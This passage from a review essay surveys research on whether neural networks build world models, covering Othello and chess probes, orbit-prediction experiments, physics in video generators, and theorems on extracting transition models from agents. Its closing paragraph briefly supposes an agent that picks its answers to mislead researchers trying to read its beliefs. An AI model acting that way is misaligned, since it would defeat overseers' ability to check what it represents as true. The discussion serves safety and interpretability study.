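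Balogh and Jelasity also used linear probes to read the board from each network's last layer. When they chose White's moves to confuse the probe, the networks trained on large datasets made some illegal moves, but between 81% and 98% of these were also illegal on the board that the probe reported. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board found by the probe plays little part in choosing moves. This seems to conflict with Karvonen's success in changing a chess network's moves by deleting a piece from its activations. But a probe on the last layer can't show what earlier layers used, so the networks may have relied on the board in those layers, though imperfectly.

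### Orbits without gravity

All of these tests examine a network on the task it was trained for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how a network learns a new task. Many rules can fit a small set of examples, and a learning system's inductive bias determines which one it learns. If a network has a model of some world, it should tend to learn rules that depend on the state of that world.

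Their main example is planetary motion. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, while Newton found a law of force that explains the ellipses and much else. The researchers trained a network on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. They then fine-tuned 100 copies, which means they trained each one further on a small new dataset of 100 examples. The answers in these datasets depended only on the Newtonian state: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

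They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The predictions were poor. The researchers then used a program that searches for a formula to fit them, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not involve distance at all. When they ran the same search on predictions from a model that had been given the true state, it found Newton's law every time. The strange formulas themselves probably mean little, since a search of this kind will return something odd for any set of bad predictions. What counts is that the network could not learn the force from examples that were sufficient for a learner with the right state.

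The results for Othello are harder to interpret. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned networks on a few labelled games. A perfect learner would score 1 both for treating identical boards alike and for telling different boards apart. The network trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62, and an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. But a network that represents the board square by square will naturally give similar answers for boards that differ by one disc, which lowers its score for telling boards apart.

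The researchers also found that networks tend to group together boards with the same legal next moves. A network fine-tuned to report the whole board often got some squares wrong, yet the board it reported had the same legal moves as the real one. This is understandable, because its original training rewarded it only for predicting moves. Linear probes can read nearly every square of Othello-GPT's board, but such a network may not rely on the whole board when it learns something new.

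### The reply from Liu and colleagues

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to how the coordinates were encoded by Vafa and colleagues, who rounded each one into one of 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. The network therefore had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lay next to bin 3,001, and it did so only roughly. In the trained network, the best linear readout of position from the tokens had an R² of about 0.86. A network without accurate positions can't accurately compute the distances that the law of gravity depends on.

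They therefore trained new networks on the raw numbers, with noise added to stop small errors from building up. This improved the predictions but did not by itself produce Newton's law. The outcome depended on how many past positions the network was given. With only two, linear probes could read the force from its activations with an R² of 0.999. With 100, the R² for the force was about 0.9, but probes could read the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998. The network with the long history had in effect learned Kepler's description, and its predictions were more accurate than those of the Newtonian network.

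The Newtonian result is less surprising than it sounds. For short time steps Δt, the next position of a planet is roughly

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + a·Δt²

where rₜ is the current position, rₜ₋₁ is the previous one and a is the acceleration. Anyone who knows the last two positions and the correct next one can recover the acceleration with a weighted sum. In these simulations the sun's mass never changed, so acceleration and force amounted to the same thing. A network that predicts well from two positions will therefore almost inevitably contain something close to the force, and a linear probe will find it. In the terms of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, this world model is barely emergent, because a simple function can nearly read it off the network's input and output.

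Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so we don't know whether their Newtonian network would learn new tasks about forces more easily. They chose a history of two steps because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more. Their reply shows that the original failure came from particular design choices, so we can't generalise from it to all networks of this type. But it is not evidence that a network will find Newton's law without such help.

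A network that tracks the shape of an ellipse has a good state representation for predicting orbits, but it would probably still do badly when fine-tuned to predict forces, because predicting orbits doesn't require computing forces. Failing a test for one world model therefore doesn't rule out another, and Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that researchers must specify the model they are testing for.

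### Physical laws in video generators

The same question arises for networks that generate video. Research on this often starts with a 2024 study by Bingyi Kang and colleagues, *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* According to *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026), that study found that making generators larger did not help them extend basic mechanics beyond their training data, and that their videos imitated the nearest training example. Current generators still break simple laws. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,280 videos from eight generators on 40 tasks, and the best generator got 57.76 out of 100. All eight scored above 93 for water settling to the same level in connected vessels. For free fall the average was 26.61, and up to 15 of those points were for visual consistency alone. Esmati and colleagues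 suggest that generators may encode more physics than their videos show. Their linear probes on a generator's activations could tell physically possible videos from impossible ones with up to 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for probes on the compressed video the generator takes as input.

Newer evidence suggests that video generators can learn at least some physical laws rather than only imitate their training videos. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained six generators on videos of lamps swinging during simulated earthquakes. A real pendulum takes about 7% longer per swing when released from 60° than from 10°. This effect was barely visible in the training videos, yet five of the six generators reproduced it after seeing two seconds of motion. Four of them also gave sensible swing times for pendulums shorter or longer than any in training,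 whereas a generator that only imitated would have used the swing time of the nearest length it had seen. From a single still frame, however, only one generator reproduced the effect, and some left the lamp hanging motionless at 60°. The researchers argue that a generator may have learned the law and still fail to work out the starting state. Collisions remained difficult even when the generator was shown correct earlier motion. When one of the generators also learned to simulate a rocking block, the block lost only 31% as much speed on hitting the floor as it should have.

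## Evidence from theorems and arguments: must capable systems have world models, and would having one mean understanding?

Each experiment so far concerns particular networks, but a general argument could cover networks in general. The best-known one comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a transcript of a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, he says that a network which compresses the statistics of text really well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". In his example, a network would have to follow a detective novel's plot and weigh its clues to predict the name that comes next when the detective reveals the murderer.

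The weak point in the argument is "really well". No network predicts text perfectly, and good prediction may require much less knowledge of the world than perfect prediction would. In simplified Connect-4, for example, a model can almost always make legal moves while ignoring the board.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that text alone can't teach meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between words and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker intends to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands talk through an undersea cable. An octopus that is very good at statistics but knows nothing of life on land listens in. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It manages small talk, but then a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of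 some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

Current language models give sensible advice about bears, but Bender and Koller could reply that the models have read more messages than the octopus. Othello-GPT is a better answer, because it learned to represent the board from the form of game records alone, so form can evidently carry a lot of the world's structure. The network still doesn't have meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, because nothing connects its 64 squares to discs on a real table. Whether meaning requires that connection is a question for the philosophy of language, and probes won't settle it. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

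### When training recovers hidden variables

Sutskever's argument also faces a mathematical obstacle, which Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) describe and partly remove in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* They assume that hidden variables, z, produce the data. Their world model is a state representation, which a network learns if its internal representation recovers z, apart from some simple change such as a different order.

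Accurate prediction alone can't identify the real hidden variables, because many sets of hidden variables can explain the same data. For example, we can turn any set of continuous variables into independent normal (bell-curve) variables, rotate those, and then reverse the first step. The rotation leaves the distribution of the normal variables unchanged, so the final variables fit the data as well as the originals did, even though they are generally mixtures of them.

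Zhang and colleagues therefore add an inductive bias towards simple solutions. They define simplicity for variables that are always 1 or −1. Any function of such variables can be written as a sum of products, and its degree is the largest number of variables in any one product. The lower the total degree of a solution's steps, the simpler the solution.

They prove that for a single task, working out the hidden variables first never reduces complexity. With many tasks, a network can build the representation once and reuse it, but it may still learn the wrong variables. Suppose the world has two hidden variables, z₁ and z₂, and there are three tasks: report z₁, report z₂ and report their product.

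| What the network represents | Degree for z₁ | Degree for z₂ | Degree for z₁z₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| z₁ and z₁z₂ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The totals are equal, so the real variables have no advantage. Their total is lower only if the network has to output z₂ more often than the product.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the tasks are an even sample of all possible functions, every representation that keeps the necessary information gives equally complex solutions on average. But if simple functions of the real variables are even slightly more common, the simplest solution to a very large number of tasks represents the real variables, though possibly in a different order or with their signs flipped.

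Next-token prediction plausibly counts as many tasks, one for each context, so the theorem gives Sutskever some support. But its conditions are strong. It describes the simplest solution, which training may not find. It also assumes that the data fully determine the hidden variables, as a list of moves determines an Othello board, whereas ordinary text does not determine most facts about the world. A few of the tasks must also involve predicting a hidden variable directly, although Zhang and colleagues expect that they can often drop this condition.

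The network's design matters too, because it affects which solutions are easy to learn. Standard networks that had learned to fit a polynomial did badly outside the range of their training data. They did much better when Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the standard activation functions with x or x².

### Reading a transition model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, claim to prove a more ambitious theorem, that agents able to pursue a wide range of goals must have a transition model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. A famous 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had seemed to show that every good controller must be a model of what it controls, but Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in that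 theorem could be a rule for taking the same action in every state.

The assumed world has finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, P, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state and never chooses actions at random. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

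The central assumption is competence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.2, for example, it succeeds at least 80% as often. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate every transition probability. The estimate, P̂, satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

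The maximum error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it maintains the same level of competence on very deep goals.

Suppose a button opens a door 35% of the time, and an observer who doesn't know this figure wants to extract it from the agent. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can raise its left hand and then open the door at most k times in 20 presses, or raise its right hand and then open the door more than k times in 20 presses. The agent can't control whether a press works, so it should pick the likelier alternative, and the observer can tell from the raised hand which one it picked. The observer repeats this with higher and higher values of k.

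| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 75% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 42% | 58% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 60% | 40% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | At most 8 |

A perfect agent changes hands at k = 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/20, or 0.35, which matches the exact value only by luck. Twenty presses make a goal of depth 41, for which the formula guarantees only that the error is at most 0.11. With 2,000 presses, this bound falls to about 0.01. An agent with δ = 0.3 might already change hands at k = 6, because 42% is more than 70% of 58%, and the estimate would then be 0.30. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a complete transition model.

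Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the extraction method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. At a goal depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption of competence. But the researchers had built these agents around an explicit learned model, so the experiment isn't evidence that agents built without a model acquire one. It supports only the extraction method.

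### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step. They need to know which action is most likely to produce the state they want, but not how likely it is. If every action opened the door with the same probability, any choice would be optimal, and an observer couldn't tell from the agent's choice whether that probability was 1% or 99%. Richens and colleagues prove that in the one-step case no method can guarantee an error below 1, which is the largest error an estimate of a probability can have.

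The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has an internal representation of the transition probabilities. The observer calculates them from the agent's answers to many questions. A table listing the right action for every goal and situation would give the same answers, so it would "contain" a world model in this sense, much as the tic-tac-toe table would pass a behavioural test. Richens and colleagues accept that they haven't shown an agent uses the model to plan. They argue that the information must at least be in the activations, since these determine the agent's choices. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require that a simple probe can read the model from the activations, and the proof doesn't guarantee this.

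The theorem also requires an unusual kind of competence. The proof needs only a small subset of the possible goals, but these are goals like counting how often a door opens. Someone could run a household very well and still be very bad at judging whether a door will open more than six times in 20 tries. A language model could likewise be very capable without meeting the theorem's conditions.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that make random choices. An agent that tosses a fair coin to decide between the two alternatives can succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices give no information about the environment. The extended theorem therefore requires δ to be less than ½, and its estimates are rougher. Cifuentes uses the numbers from the door example, with δ = 0.2. An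 agent that never randomises would have to switch from "more than k" to "at most k" at exactly k = 7. An agent that randomises must favour "more than k" up to k = 5 and "at most k" from k = 8, but it can favour either at k = 6 and k = 7, so the estimate could be 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35.

Cifuentes also allows for worlds that the agent can't fully observe, and the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell. There is also no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts, and it only needs to know which alternative is likelier. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes. In a world where everything looks the same, an agent could then be optimal without knowing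 any of the transition probabilities. Such goals are arguably more realistic, since a real system can judge its success only by what it observes.

### Two sceptics and the models of 2026

None of these theorems shows that today's language models have world models, and some prominent researchers doubt that they do. LeCun argues that text misses most of how the physical world works, and that this is why there are still no domestic robots or cars that can drive themselves everywhere. He and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". In a talk covered by The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimated that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through vision. The byte count is a weak argument, since children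 born blind take in far less data and still learn how objects behave. But they can touch and move things, so their case doesn't show that text is enough.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, attributes the success of language models to "approximate retrieval" from what they have memorised. He argues that they can't plan reliably on their own and should propose plans for a separate program to check against an explicit model of the task. His group tested language models on puzzles about stacking blocks, then replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words. The models of 2023 did much worse on the renamed puzzles, although the logic was the same. In 2024 the group reported that OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, solved nearly all the ordinary puzzles but only about half of the renamed ones.

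Neither objection applies very well to the leading models of late 2026. These models learn from images and from feedback on their own attempts, so they are no longer evidence about what can be learned from language alone. They also finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians, so the claim that they can't plan is no longer credible. LeCun's examples from the physical world need separate evidence, because skill with code and proofs is little evidence of skill with objects.

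High performance doesn't reveal the mechanism, though. A coding agent can run its program, read the error messages and try again, so the computer supplies some results that an internal transition model would otherwise have to predict. This is close to the arrangement Kambhampati recommended. The rest of the agent's performance could come from a transition model inside the network, a very large set of heuristics, or both.

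Mitchell's criteria are more useful here than a list of successes. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she suggests asking which questions a world model should be able to answer, how easily the system can get the answers from it, and how well it helps the system adapt to new situations. *Part 1* gives an example of poor adaptation. A program had become very good at Breakout, a video game in which the player bats a ball at bricks with a paddle. When researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels, the program's performance collapsed. Sutskever now also sees adaptation as a weakness, saying in Patel's podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

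Mitchell suspects that people form abstract models partly because their memory and energy are limited and their surroundings keep changing. A large network can store a far larger number of specific rules than a person can, so it has less need for an abstract model, at least until it has to handle something new.

### Would a world model amount to understanding?

The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that Othello-GPT was compelling evidence that language models build world models, and that he was comfortable saying they understand the world to some extent. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) question whether having a world model amounts to understanding. They claim that understanding takes more than tracking states and transitions, but they don't claim that AI systems can't understand anything.

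One of their examples comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether a number is prime, someone places that many dominoes in a row and tips the first. If the machine finds a divisor, a certain stretch of dominoes falls. If the number is 641, that stretch stays up. A world model that tracks every domino could predict this, and could explain that any given domino didn't fall because none of its neighbours did. But the illuminating explanation is that 641 is prime, which isn't in any list of standing and fallen dominoes.

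One could reply that "641 is prime" should be one of the states in the model. Gupta and Pruthi object that if researchers may add any abstract idea they like, they can repair every failure to understand by adding another state, and the theory becomes impossible to refute. This seems too strong, because Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require researchers to specify in advance what they are looking for. Someone could predict that a network trained on the dominoes represents divisibility, probe for it and find nothing. The domino example still shows that a model can be complete at one level of description and miss the explanation a person would want.

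Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, raises a different problem, which remains even if the model contains every useful idea. Two systems could have the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes, and so give identical answers to every question about the map. Suppose both then receive a full report on which of the 15 possible connections exist in a new area. One draws a new map from the report, while the other can only keep using the old one. Questions about the first map can't show which system is able to learn the second.

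Wu accepts that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. If that is all Ng means by understanding, the evidence supports him. But the evidence doesn't show whether the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples. Learning a game from written rules would be a different ability, and a system might have either one without the other. So "understanding" can cover several abilities that need separate tests, and a successful probe or intervention is evidence for only some of them.

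For safety researchers, whether a system understands the world may matter less than whether they can read what it represents as true. A readable internal model could help them notice when a system asserts something it represents as false, or check a plan in a setting that people can't model themselves. Richens and colleagues hope to extract such models from capable agents, and their theorem implies that the results become more accurate as the agents improve. But their method assumes the agent is competent, and it recovers how the world works rather than what the agent believes. To recover the beliefs of an agent that may be wrong, researchers would have to assume that it acts almost optimally given those beliefs. An agent that chose its answers to mislead them would violate that assumption.
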